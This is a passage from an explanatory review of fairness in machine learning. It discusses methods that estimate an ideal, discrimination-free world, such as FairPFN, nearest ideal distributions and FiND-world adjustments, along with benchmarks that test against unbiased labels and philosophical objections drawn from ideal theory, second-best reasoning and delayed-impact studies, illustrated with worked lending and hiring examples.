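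5. They adjust FairPFN to reduce its errors against the fair labels.

Suppose one of these synthetic models gives a positive label when U − 0.3A is above 0.4. A person with U = 0.5 and A = 1 scores 0.2, so their biased label is negative. Removing A's influence raises their score to 0.5, which makes their fair label positive. FairPFN learned from about 1.5 million such models.

The researchers tested FairPFN on 600 new synthetic datasets with known causal effects. In 40 percent of them, no competing method matched or beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy, even though some competitors had access to the true causal model. On the law-school data and the Adult census data, the protected attribute changed FairPFN's predictions by less than 0.01 on average, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unconstrained model. To measure this effect on real data, however, the researchers had to assume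 a causal graph, which is the kind of knowledge FairPFN is meant to make unnecessary.

FairPFN estimates a world in which A has no effect, but it does not let the user choose the reference group. Setting A's weights to zero removes its influence, and the resulting treatment may not match that of either group, so the synthetic data determine the standard applied to everyone.

FairPFN's causal assumptions are built into its training data. Many causal models fit any real table, and FairPFN in effect averages their fair predictions, giving more weight to models that fit well and that were common in training. In those models, nothing causes the protected attribute A and no one is missing from the table, so any association between A and another variable beyond chance comes from an effect of A. Selection bias breaks this rule and may be undetectable from the table alone. FairPFN behaved like an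 ordinary classifier when tested on data in which something else influenced A, and also on data with several protected attributes. On the law-school data, it reduced the influence of race but made predictions more strongly related to sex.

### The nearest ideal distribution

Sharma and colleagues use neither causal graphs nor individual counterfactuals. They look for the nearest distribution that is ideal in the sense given earlier, so that ordinary training on it is already fair. To state the definition exactly, let C assign a cost to each kind of mistake, and let h_C be the classifier with the lowest expected cost on a distribution D. Let Δ(h, D) be a measure of unfairness, such as the gap between groups in acceptance rates among people with positive labels. Then D is ideal if

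Δ(h_C, D) = 0 for every C

The classifier may use group membership. If a single feature is normally distributed among each group's positives and among its negatives, D is ideal for equal opportunity exactly when both groups have the same base rate, the same distance between the positives' mean and the negatives' mean in standard deviations, and the same ratio of the positives' standard deviation to the negatives'.

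For example, suppose half of each group repays and all standard deviations are 10. In group 1, repayers average 60 and defaulters 50. In group 2, repayers average 45 and defaulters 40. The most accurate cutoffs, 55 and 42.5, accept 69 percent of group 1's repayers but only 60 percent of group 2's, because the score is less informative about group 2.

One of the researchers' methods, which they call affirmative action, changes only the disadvantaged group's distribution. Here, in the nearest ideal distribution, group 2's averages move to about 47.2 and 37.8, and its standard deviations fall to about 9.5. The average repayer and the average defaulter are then one standard deviation apart, as in group 1, and the best classifier accepts 69 percent of repayers in each group.

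The best cutoff for group 2 is still 42.5, so a bank that trained on the ideal distribution would use the same rule as before and still accept only 60 percent of group 2's actual repayers. Rescaling group 2's scores would not help, because it would change the distance between the averages and the spread in the same proportion. The calculation shows that the bank needs a more informative score for group 2, but it does not provide one. Sharma and colleagues propose using the distance to the ideal distribution to measure bias in training data and guide data collection.

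The method can do more when the data has many features. The researchers applied it to the internal representations that a language model, Llama-2 7B, formed of short biographies, and then predicted each person's occupation. For every occupation, the method reduced the gap between men and women in how often the predictions were correct. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.79, roughly the same as with other methods. In another test, they steered a language model to write more joyful film reviews, but the steering worked less well for horror films than for comedies. A moderate adjustment improved the steering for horror films relative to comedies, but a large one made the steering less effective.

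A developer can check whether the features are roughly normal, but no data can show that the nearest ideal distribution resembles a world without discrimination.

### Decisions repeated over time

Past decisions can also affect the data that later decisions use. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends rank matching to this setting. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions over time, to earn as much reward as possible. The paper's main example is a 12-week program to reduce opioid misuse, in which a policy decides each week whether a patient gets a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counselor.

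Each week, the method ranks a patient's pain score among members of the same group with the same previous state and action, then estimates the score at that rank in every group. The policy receives the full set of scores, one for each group the patient could have belonged to, and learns from an average of the corresponding rewards. The method therefore aims at counterfactual fairness without having to choose one reference group.

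In data on 207 patients, the researchers estimated how often a policy would choose a different action if the patient's group changed. For ethnicity, the rate was 46 percent for a policy that used ethnicity directly, 17 percent for one that ignored it and 10 percent for the new method. For sex, the policy that ignored it did slightly better than the new method, at 6 percent compared with 9. The estimated total rewards were almost the same for all the policies.

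The method assumes that a single background factor determines each measurement once the patient's group, previous state and action are fixed, and that more of this factor always means a higher value. Under these assumptions, ranks stay the same across groups. The researchers point out that they used their own method to estimate the counterfactual scores in the fairness test on real patients. If ranks do not stay the same, the 10 percent figure could be wrong too.

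## Accuracy and fairness when measured against unbiased labels

A test of a fairness method is most convincing when the outcomes it is measured against come from neither the method nor the biased record. Researchers have obtained such outcomes by adding bias to data they treat as clean, or by collecting a second set of labels for the same people. Others have measured against an estimated fair world, so their results depend on how accurate the estimate is.

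### When a constraint finds the right rule

Whether a fairness constraint helps depends partly on how much bias the record contains. Return to the two equally large groups who take a test. Half of each group scores high, and 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers are qualified. This time an employer has data on everyone, but its staff recorded some of group 2's qualified members as unqualified. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions under three hiring rules, judged first by the record and then by the true labels:

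| Rule | Record, half mislabeled | Record, four fifths mislabeled | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire high scorers from group 1 only | 77.5 | 85 | 65 |
| Hire high scorers from both groups | 72.5 | 68 | 80 |
| Hire nobody | 62.5 | 70 | 50 |

Ordinary training produces the first rule in both cases because it is the most accurate on the recorded labels. The other two rules satisfy demographic parity. If staff mislabeled half of group 2's qualified members, the parity rule that is most accurate on the recorded labels is to hire high scorers from both groups, which is also the best rule on the true labels. Requiring parity then lowers accuracy by 5 points on the recorded labels but raises it by 15 points on the true labels. If staff mislabeled four fifths, the parity rule that is most accurate on the recorded labels is to hire nobody, which is less accurate on the true labels than the first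 rule.

In this example, the constraint stops working once staff mislabel more than three quarters of those people. If they mislabel fewer than three eighths, ordinary training already finds the right rule, so the constraint changes nothing. If group 2 made up only a quarter of the applicants, training with the constraint would find the right rule however many of that group's qualified members staff mislabeled, because group 1's correct labels would outweigh the errors. Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem for equal opportunity also has a condition on noise and group size, and Sharma and Deshpande give conditions for demographic parity.

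Favier and colleagues attribute the apparent trade-off to measuring both fairness and accuracy on data that one assumes are biased. They credit the same observation to Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*

### Adding bias to clean data

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, gave each person in their datasets an unbiased label and a biased one. They made the biased labels by changing some of the unbiased labels in a way that depended on the protected attribute. They trained models on the biased labels and tested them against both sets.

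Some of the datasets were entirely artificial, with features and unbiased labels that were independent of the protected attribute. Others came from the COMPAS records on reoffending. The researchers treated the recorded outcomes as unbiased, removed people until the groups had equal base rates, and then added label bias. They knew that treating the outcomes as unbiased was a convenience. The records come from one Florida county, cover only two years per person, and miss undetected crimes.

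The comparison included an ordinary model trained on the biased labels, an ideal one trained on the unbiased labels and a random baseline. There were also three fairness-aware models. One used reweighing, and the other two minimized

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + η(p̄₁ − p̄₂)²

The first term is small when the model gives the recorded labels high probabilities. The second penalizes the gap between the groups' average predictions, p̄₁ and p̄₂, with weight η. One of these models calculated the averages on its training data, while the other, which the researchers call semi-supervised, used a separate set of people without labels.

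Under label bias, models with high fairness sometimes did worse than the ordinary model on the biased labels but better on the unbiased ones. Their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias. In a version of the COMPAS data where the groups' base rates still differed, fairness at first reduced accuracy on the unbiased labels and improved it only once label bias was large.

Favier and colleagues also observe that as label bias increased, the ordinary model's accuracy on the biased labels fell, then rose again at very high levels of bias. At those levels, group membership almost determined the recorded label, so a model that relied on group membership alone predicted the label well. High accuracy on recorded labels can therefore be a sign that they are severely biased.

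In their second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20 percent and made positives increasingly rare among the protected group's training examples. The ordinary model favored the unprotected group, while reweighing and the penalty on training data overcorrected and favored the protected group. All three lost accuracy as selection bias grew. Only the semi-supervised model kept the groups' acceptance rates nearly equal, and it was more accurate than the ordinary model on both sets of labels. Favier and colleagues' result about parity on skewed samples explains the difference, since the unlabeled data that the semi-supervised model used did not have the training data's skew.

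A bank might try the same approach by measuring parity among all its applicants, including those whose repayment it never observed. This works only if the applicants are a fair sample. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer wrote that the paper's assumption of fair unlabeled data was a critical limitation and doubted that such data would be easy to gather. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with its execution.

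Favier and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with more methods. They generated a protected attribute and a label independently, so that base rates were equal, and then generated features that depended on both. After adding label or selection bias, they trained each method on the biased data and tested it on the fair data.

Adversarial debiasing trains a model against a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions. It performed best under label bias but struggled under selection bias. A method that learns a new representation of people's features performed poorly under both kinds of bias. A third method, which adjusts each feature separately, was less affected by increasing bias than the others. The researchers suspect this is because they had also generated each feature in their data separately.

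Reweighing did poorly under both biases, even though in theory it suits selection bias. The researchers suspected that the type of model, a random forest, was the cause, but selection may also have changed the overall share of positives, which reweighing does not change. Whatever the cause, knowing the type of bias was not enough to choose a method that worked.

Legast, Fouss and Calders used more realistic data, adding label and selection bias to real datasets that contained little discrimination. They tested leaving out the protected attribute, reweighing, and massaging, which changes selected labels in both groups to reduce the gap between them. How well these methods worked depended on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset. A ranking of methods from one simulation may therefore not hold for other data.

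### Students with two sets of labels

Simulated bias follows a rule the researcher wrote. *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions* (2023), which introduces a dataset with two sets of labels, argues that simulated data is unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. Lenders and Calders (2022) had already demonstrated the dataset in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, where the decision-makers were biased against men.

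The dataset covers 856 students and includes information such as their sex, alcohol consumption and study time. The fair label is whether each student passed an exam. For the biased label, Lenders and Calders asked people to predict the students' results from this information after priming them, which biased their predictions against male students. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) argues that the dataset is useful because a single fairness metric is not enough to evaluate a method, whereas two sets of labels show how well a model trained on biased decisions predicts the fair ones.

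In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the dataset to benchmark ten fairness methods. They trained models on the human predictions and tested them on both sets of labels, averaging over five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the human predictions, as in most earlier benchmarks, but more accurate when tested on the exam results.

The ranking of the methods also changed. Those with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. The hiring example shows how this can happen. When four fifths of group 2's qualified members are mislabeled, hiring nobody and hiring high scorers from both groups both satisfy parity perfectly. Hiring nobody is more accurate on the recorded labels, at 70 percent compared with 68, but it is correct for only 50 percent of people, while hiring high scorers is correct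 for 80 percent. A method that preserves as much accuracy on the recorded labels as possible may also preserve the annotators' mistakes.

This matters because most fairness benchmarks have only one set of labels. Defrance and colleagues also tested the methods on five US census datasets, each with more than 600,000 people, and compared their performance on the recorded labels at a given level of fairness. They believe those labels contain no label bias, so the reversal may not occur there. For hiring decisions or arrests, where prejudice may well affect the label, the same comparison could lead someone to choose the wrong method.

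The evidence comes from a small dataset whose bias is partly artificial, because the researchers induced it. Defrance and colleagues describe the exam results as less biased rather than unbiased, since teaching or marking could have disadvantaged some students. Still, people actually made the errors in the biased labels, and nobody constructed the exam results to satisfy a fairness criterion.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) tests a method that models the annotators' errors directly and requires no fairness constraint. Let h be the model's probability that a student passed, n the chance that annotators fail a student who passed, and p the chance that they pass a student who failed. The model's implied probability that the recorded label is a pass is then

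h(1 − n) + (1 − h)p

Suppose annotators record a fail for 20 percent of the boys who passed and never record a pass for a boy who failed. If the model gives a boy a 0.9 chance of having passed, the probability of a recorded pass is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training compares the annotators' labels with 0.72 instead of 0.9, so it does not push the model to copy their prejudice.

When scored against the exam results, this method had a higher F1 score than the other fairness methods tested. F1 combines the share of predicted passes that are correct with the share of actual passes that the model predicts. When scored against the annotators' labels, the other methods appeared better. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, however, because the researchers assumed that the annotators' error rates were known, and only the new method used them.

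A company could estimate these rates by auditing a small sample. In tests on synthetic data with a true error rate of 0.3, the method was most accurate when the assumed rate was also 0.3, and small mistakes in the assumed rate did little harm. Learning the error rates together with the model does not work, because different combinations of error rates and model fit the biased labels equally well.

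Small samples are also a problem. Only 67 girls and 82 boys in the student data failed the exam, so there was little evidence about how often annotators passed someone who had failed. A simpler version that assumed annotators never made this mistake had a higher F1 score than the full version, perhaps because it did not depend on a poor estimate.

The researchers also used celebrity photographs with original and cleaned labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. A model trained on the cleaned labels had an F1 score about 10 percent higher than one trained on the original labels. The new method achieved part of this gain while training on the original labels. It did much better when it accounted for label errors related to smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones together than for only one of them, which suggests that correcting bias for a single attribute can leave much of the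 error in place.

### Why every group metric can hold in the FiND world

A bank may have no second set of labels, and no records exist from a world without discrimination. Leininger and colleagues therefore estimate what people's data would look like in the FiND world, where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome.

The FiND world's equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the impossibility theorem, so an imperfect model can satisfy several group metrics there. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in each group repay a loan, and a model gives group 1 these results:

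| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 50 | 10 |
| Defaulted | 10 | 30 |

If group 2 has the same table, every group metric holds even though the model makes mistakes. The bank accepts 60 percent of each group, so demographic parity holds. It wrongly rejects 10 of 60 repayers and wrongly accepts 10 of 40 defaulters in each group, so equalized odds holds. In each group, 50 of the 60 applicants it accepts repay, so predictive parity, the version of calibration for yes-or-no predictions, also holds.

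Equal base rates alone do not guarantee identical tables. Group 2 could also have 60 repayers but a less informative credit score, so that the bank accepts only 40 of them, along with 20 defaulters. Parity would hold, but equalized odds and predictive parity would not. Leininger and colleagues rule this out by making the stronger assumption that group membership in the FiND world is unrelated to both the features and the outcome. If the features and the outcome have the same joint distribution in both groups, any model that uses only those features produces the same table for each group, apart from chance.

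This requires that the groups do not differ for other reasons. If one group were younger and age affected repayment, the groups could have different base rates even if group membership had no effect. The causal graph that Leininger and colleagues use excludes such associations.

### Credit simulations and Wisconsin mortgages

Leininger and colleagues simulated 25 credit datasets, each with a real-world version and a FiND version. They applied fairadapt and warping, the two rank-matching methods described earlier, to the real-world data. They then trained a model, without a fairness constraint, on each version and tested it on data of the same kind.

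They did the same with 83,808 Wisconsin mortgage applications from 2022, for which the true FiND world is unknown. Lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants.

The fairness scores in the table equal 1 minus the gap between the groups, so 1 is perfect. The last column, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

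| Data | Demographic parity | False positives | False negatives | Predictive parity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, real world | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, FiND world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Wisconsin, real world | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
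| Wisconsin, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Wisconsin, warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

In the simulation, both adjustments almost matched the FiND world's parity score. The gaps in false positives and false negatives also shrank. Predictive parity was already high in the real-world data and worsened slightly after adjustment. In Wisconsin, all four fairness scores improved.

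The AUC column is weaker evidence that improving fairness did not reduce accuracy, because each model was tested on different labels. The Wisconsin AUC of 0.713, for instance, measures how well a model trained on warped data predicts warped labels. Black applicants were also only 5.2 percent of the sample, about 4,400 people, so even large changes to their records could have little effect on the overall AUC.

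The Wisconsin label records whether a lender approved the loan, and the data don't include repayment. The adjusted models therefore predict whom lenders would approve in an estimated world where race has no effect. They could still reproduce poor lending decisions that have nothing to do with race.

Leininger and colleagues also propose a way to check whether an adjustment has approximated the FiND world. They train 11 models on the real-world data, starting with no fairness penalty and increasing it until the gap between the groups' average predictions is below about one percentage point. They then test all 11 on the adjusted data. In the simulated FiND world, AUC rises as the models become fairer. If it also rises on the adjusted data, they conclude that the adjustment has worked. Both methods passed this check in the simulation and in Wisconsin, although the improvements in Wisconsin were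 small.

### Equal base rates as an assumption

These experiments may remove the trade-off by definition. The FiND world has equal base rates, and Wick and colleagues gave the groups equal base rates in most of their unbiased data. It would not be surprising if models that treat the groups alike did better under those conditions.

Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their claim may appear to "beg the question." They reply that fair models can still be inaccurate, since a random classifier is fair. In the hiring example, hiring nobody also satisfies parity but is the least accurate rule on the true labels. When base rates are equal, fairness can improve accuracy, but experiments are still needed to show whether a particular method achieves this.

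This is a good defense of the experiments, but it does not justify the assumption. Wick and colleagues discuss a result by Menon and Williamson (2018), who found that maximum accuracy and fairness are compatible only if the label is independent of the protected attribute. Wick and colleagues consider this independence reasonable in many situations but leave practitioners to decide whether it holds in theirs. In their COMPAS experiment, where it did not hold, fairness reduced accuracy until label bias became large.

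A NeurIPS reviewer took the objection further, arguing that if researchers assume the data are biased, there was never a trade-off with true accuracy, only with accuracy on incorrect labels. The reviewer worried that the paper was arguing against a view few people held. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that there might be more confusion about label bias than they had thought.

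The student data are the best answer to the objection of circularity. Nobody set the pass rates of boys and girls to be equal, and *ProbLog4Fairness* reports that their exam results differ somewhat. Even so, the fairer models in ABCFair predicted those results more accurately. Fairness and accuracy can therefore improve together on a real dataset without a researcher building equal base rates into it, although one small dataset cannot show how common this is.

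The objection is stronger against the Wisconsin study. The adjustments treat the whole 19-percentage-point gap in approval rates as unfair, an assumption Leininger and colleagues state openly. A lender who thinks some of the gap reflects legitimate differences in credit history would choose a world with unequal base rates, where the metrics can conflict again. The results show that the metrics agree in the adjusted world, but they cannot show that it is the right world for judging a lender.

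### Adjustments that misplace individuals

The check on adjusted data also cannot detect whether an adjustment gave the right values to the right people. Dina and Rosa, for example, both belong to the underpaid group. On fair pay, Dina would earn 44 and Rosa 60, but warping gives Dina 55 and Rosa 50. Suppose both are in the test data and have the same age and the same values for every other feature the method leaves unadjusted. If someone swapped their complete adjusted records, including the labels, the test table would contain the same rows. The 11 models would also stay the same, because they were trained on unadjusted data. Every result of the check would therefore be the same, but a bank that requires an income of 52 would now lend to Rosa instead of Dina.

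The same is true if someone shuffles the adjusted records among group members with the same unadjusted features. The check therefore cannot distinguish an adjustment that compensates the people harmed by discrimination from one that gives their compensation to others. Favier and colleagues warn that, for the health care algorithm that used cost as a measure of need, a correction that changes the wrong patients' labels may move the data even further from the fair world.

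The check can also pass an adjustment that equalizes the groups at the wrong level. Raising Black applicants' approval rate to the white rate removes the gap, but so does lowering the white rate to the Black rate. A model that treats the groups alike fits the adjusted data better in either case, even though the second adjustment makes no one more likely to be approved.

The check is still useful as a minimum requirement because it can show when an adjustment leaves most of the gap in place. Bothmann and colleagues did compare individuals' ranks in their simulations, but only with a fair world that already assumed people keep their ranks. Adding that assumption to the definition would rule out the swap between Dina and Rosa, but the check still could not detect the swap.

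When the recorded labels are wrong, researchers could run a stricter test by adjusting the annotators' predictions about the 856 students and counting how many of the adjusted labels match each student's actual exam result. A method that equalized boys and girls by changing the wrong students' labels would do badly. This test is impossible with the Wisconsin data because nobody knows which applicants would have received a mortgage in a world where race had no effect.

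## Whether decisions in an unjust world should follow an ideal one

Even if a bank could estimate an ideal world perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to lend as though its applicants lived there, since they will repay their loans from the wages they actually earn. Political philosophers similarly disagree about how far an idea of a just society can guide people in an unjust one.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

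Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, traces the disagreement to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes ideal from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory sets out the principles of a just society, assuming that people comply with them and circumstances are favorable. Non-ideal theory covers what to do when people do not comply or when history has left a society unjust. Rawls put ideal theory first because its principles provide both a target for reform and a standard for judging existing institutions, and researchers in fair machine learning use ideal worlds in the same two ways.

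Tang and colleagues illustrate the choice with a music school's admissions. Someone taking the ideal approach imagines a world where admissions are fair, then compares the school with it. Someone taking the non-ideal approach starts from the injustices in the current process and tries to make future admissions less biased.

In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), the philosopher Charles Mills objected that ideal theorists tend to leave out "actual historic oppression and its legacy in the present." A theorist who starts by imagining a society with no history of oppression may never study how oppression works, and may then propose reforms that reproduce it.

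The economist Amartya Sen argued that knowing what perfect justice looks like is neither sufficient nor necessary for ranking real alternatives. It is not sufficient because two alternatives can fall short of the ideal in different respects. For example, a bank might be able to equalize either its acceptance rates or its error rates, and knowing that both would be equal in an ideal world does not help it choose. Fazelpour and Lipton similarly interpret the impossibility theorem as showing that a single decision-maker, which controls only its own predictions, cannot end every disparity at once and may widen one gap by closing another. Knowing the ideal is not necessary because people can see that a bank does better by accepting reliable borrowers from both groups than by refusing those in one of them, without first describing a just economy.

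Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), keeps ideals but gives them a smaller role. On her account, people should start from a complaint, look for its cause and ask who should remove it. An ideal is then a hypothesis about how to solve the problem, and people should revise it if it fails in practice. Anderson discusses the argument that governments should end race-conscious policies, including affirmative action, because a just society would ignore race. If that ideal is a hypothesis, people need to ask whether race-blind policies would bring about such a society, given how people have treated one another so far. Those policies may instead block attempts to repair past injustice.

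### Injustices that group comparisons miss

Fazelpour and Lipton apply these criticisms to fairness metrics, most of which compare groups. Suppose a judge denies parole to every defendant without considering the details of any case. The judge treats all groups alike, so a parity metric shows no problem, but the defendants did not get the hearing they were due. Similarly, an employer who marks down staff because of their height or weight can pass every test that covers only race and sex.

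Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, adds the example of price collusion. Sellers' pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Customers in every group would then overpay, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Comparing the actual world with one where the protected attribute has no effect would not reveal it either.

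Metrics can also hide the causes of a gap. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two disparities in US higher education. East Asian students are better represented than white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while black students are less well represented because of one. Both disparities violate demographic parity, so a college that only enforced parity would treat them as the same problem.

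This criticism is weaker against ideal worlds built from causal models, because the modeler has to state which effects of race to remove. Fazelpour and Lipton reply that causal methods explain how a trait influenced a prediction but usually leave out how the proposed remedy will affect the wider society.

### The second-best theorem

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an optimum requires several conditions and one cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best course and may make things worse. A polluting monopoly is a common illustration. An efficient economy would have neither the monopoly nor the uncontrolled pollution. But monopolists restrict output to keep prices high, so if the government cannot control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase it.

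The unjust lending world has the same structure. Members of group 2 with an ability above 0.4 would repay on the ideal world's fair wage, but on their actual wage only those above 0.6 do. Suppose that a borrower who repays gains 100 from the loan and one who defaults loses 100. If the bank can measure ability, the results for the 1,000 members of group 2 are:

| Wage | Bank's cutoff | Loans repaid | Defaults | Total gain to borrowers |
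|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.4 | 600 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Unfair | 0.4 | 400 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Unfair | 0.6 | 400 | 0 | 40,000 |

The bank does not set wages. If it adopts the ideal world's cutoff while wages stay unfair, it halves the group's total gain, from 40,000 to 20,000. The theorem shows that a partial step toward an ideal does not necessarily help, though it does not imply that every such step does harm. The bank therefore has to work out the effects.

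Fazelpour and Lipton describe a case where closing a gap in acceptance rates between men and women helped the wrong applicants. Lipton and other researchers had studied methods that aim for equal acceptance rates without using the protected attribute in the decision. On admissions data from a graduate program in computer science, one such method used applicants' subfields as a proxy for gender. It favored people in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalized people in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It therefore penalized women applying in machine learning, although subfields like that one most needed more women. The method could also encourage future applicants to choose subfields where women were already well represented.

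### A loan that would be good in a fair world

Now suppose that the bank knows only which group each applicant belongs to. A member of group 2 has a 0.4 chance of repaying at present wages and would have a 0.6 chance in a world of equal pay. If p is the chance of repayment, the borrower's expected gain is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

The average borrower would gain 20 from a loan in the ideal world but loses 20 in the actual one. If the bank lends to all 1,000 members of the group because they would be good risks in a fair world, 400 of them gain, but 600 people whom employers already underpay lose, and the group as a whole is 20,000 worse off.

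The result depends on how much a default costs the borrower. If it costs 50 instead of 100, the loan has an expected gain of 10 even at present wages. If it costs 200, the loan is a bad idea in both worlds. The loan is a good idea in the ideal world but a bad one at present wages only when a default costs between about 67 and 150.

Who loses if the applicant fails also matters. Suppose the applicant wants a scholarship and gains 100 by finishing the course but loses nothing by dropping out. With a 0.4 chance of finishing, the expected gain is 40, so awarding the scholarship based on ideal-world chances does not harm this applicant, although it may cost the funder money or deny the scholarship to someone more likely to finish.

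The objection does not apply if only the record is distorted. In that case, members of group 2 have a 0.6 chance of repaying in the actual world, so each loan to them has an expected gain of 20. A bank that relies on the distorted record denies applicants that gain.

A bank may not know which situation it is in. If it thinks there is a probability q that the record is distorted and otherwise that pay is unjust, the applicant's overall chance of repaying is

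0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is above the borrower's break-even point of 0.5 only if q is above 0.5. An audit of the bank's records could therefore help applicants more than a more precise estimate of the ideal world.

### Delayed impact

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this kind of harm with credit scores. In their model, a loan raises the borrower's score if they repay and lowers it if they default. A lending policy causes "active harm" to a group if the group's average score falls. For their simulation, they assumed that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so the expected change for a borrower is

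75p − 150(1 − p)

A borrower's score should rise on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 0.8 to break even. If it maximizes profit, the bank lends only to people whose scores should rise on average, but it refuses people with a chance between two thirds and 0.8, who would also benefit on average. Liu and colleagues prove that profit maximization never causes active harm if the bank needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does.

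A fairness constraint can improve on this by making the bank lend to people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 0.8. It can also make the bank lend to so many people who are likely to default that their losses outweigh the other borrowers' gains. Demographic parity is most likely to cause this harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then chooses a common acceptance rate mainly to suit the larger group. That rate may be far too high for the smaller one.

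The simulation used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a population that was 18 percent black and 82 percent white. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score. Profit maximization and equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people who would repay, did not. When the loss was ten times the profit, the bank was so cautious that none of the three policies lowered black borrowers' average score.

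Liu and colleagues found settings where equal opportunity causes harm and demographic parity brings improvement. Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend to fewer members of the disadvantaged group than profit maximization would.

If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends to too few people in that group, so fairness constraints help in a wider range of cases than when the scores are accurate. This agrees with the loan example, where, if the record is wrong, the bank is right to lend as it would in the ideal world.

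The model assumes that refusal has no effect on people's average score, although Liu and colleagues explain how to add one. Adding it could reverse a conclusion. If being refused lowers an applicant's score by 30 points, perhaps because they turn to a more expensive lender, a loan expected to lower it by 20 does less harm.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy is better for both the bank and its applicants once lending has changed people's scores. They compare policies that give different weights to fairness and to the bank's losses. In one version, fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, and giving it more weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Some extra weight on fairness then benefits the bank or its applicants without hurting the other if disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even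 point would later cost the bank less after getting a loan than after being refused one.

If fairness instead means equal burdens, the bank may accept fewer people from the advantaged group, so its gain from one group must also outweigh its loss from the other. On credit-score data, policies that put only a small weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones, at least when refusing an applicant cost the bank nothing.

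Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the bank may gain from borrowers' misfortune if it measures its losses by accuracy. Suppose a loan goes badly and lowers someone's chance of repaying the next one from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance that refusing this person is a mistake also falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the bank's predictions become more accurate because the borrower is worse off.

### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

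Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, make a broader case against constraining decisions by causal definitions of fairness. They simulate a college with 100,000 applicants and a fixed share of places to offer. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects both preparation and test scores, and the college sees only an applicant's race and score. Each stakeholder values admitting an applicant with features x at

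P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

Stakeholders may disagree about λ, the value of diversity, but none has a negative λ. For each causal definition of fairness the researchers tested, they found a policy that all these stakeholders would prefer to the best policy satisfying the definition. It filled the same number of places but produced more graduates and a more diverse class. For most of the definitions, including counterfactual fairness, they prove that such an alternative exists for almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense.

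Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. Suppose the highest chance any applicant has is 60 percent, and group 1's high scorers have it. Counterfactual fairness requires that these applicants would also have had a 60 percent chance, on average, as members of group 2, where they might have had any score. Since nobody's chance is above 60 percent, the average can reach 60 percent only if every score in group 2 gives a 60 percent chance. The same reasoning applied to group 1 gives everyone there a 60 percent chance too. If there are places for only 20 percent of applicants, everyone's chance must be 20 percent instead.

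The argument depends on each applicant having a wide range of possible counterfactual scores. If group membership lowers every member's score by exactly five points, as in the employer's test, each applicant has only one counterfactual score, and a college can be counterfactually fair by adding the points back. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. They also consider adding a feature that race does not affect, such as age. The college could then use age to choose among applicants, but it still could not use test scores.

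The phrase "every stakeholder" covers only people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. It excludes anyone who believes that applicants have a right to the same chance whatever their race, even if the results are worse. The theorem also concerns rules for making decisions, so it is not an argument against using an ideal world to assess a college. And it allows some adjustments, since every policy that these stakeholders could not jointly improve on uses a cutoff for each group, and the cutoffs may differ.

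Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest choosing policies by their expected results and counting diversity as one of those results. This still requires causal knowledge, but about how admission affects a student rather than what the student would have been like as a member of another race. They acknowledge that estimating those effects and finding out what people value are difficult.

### Who must act

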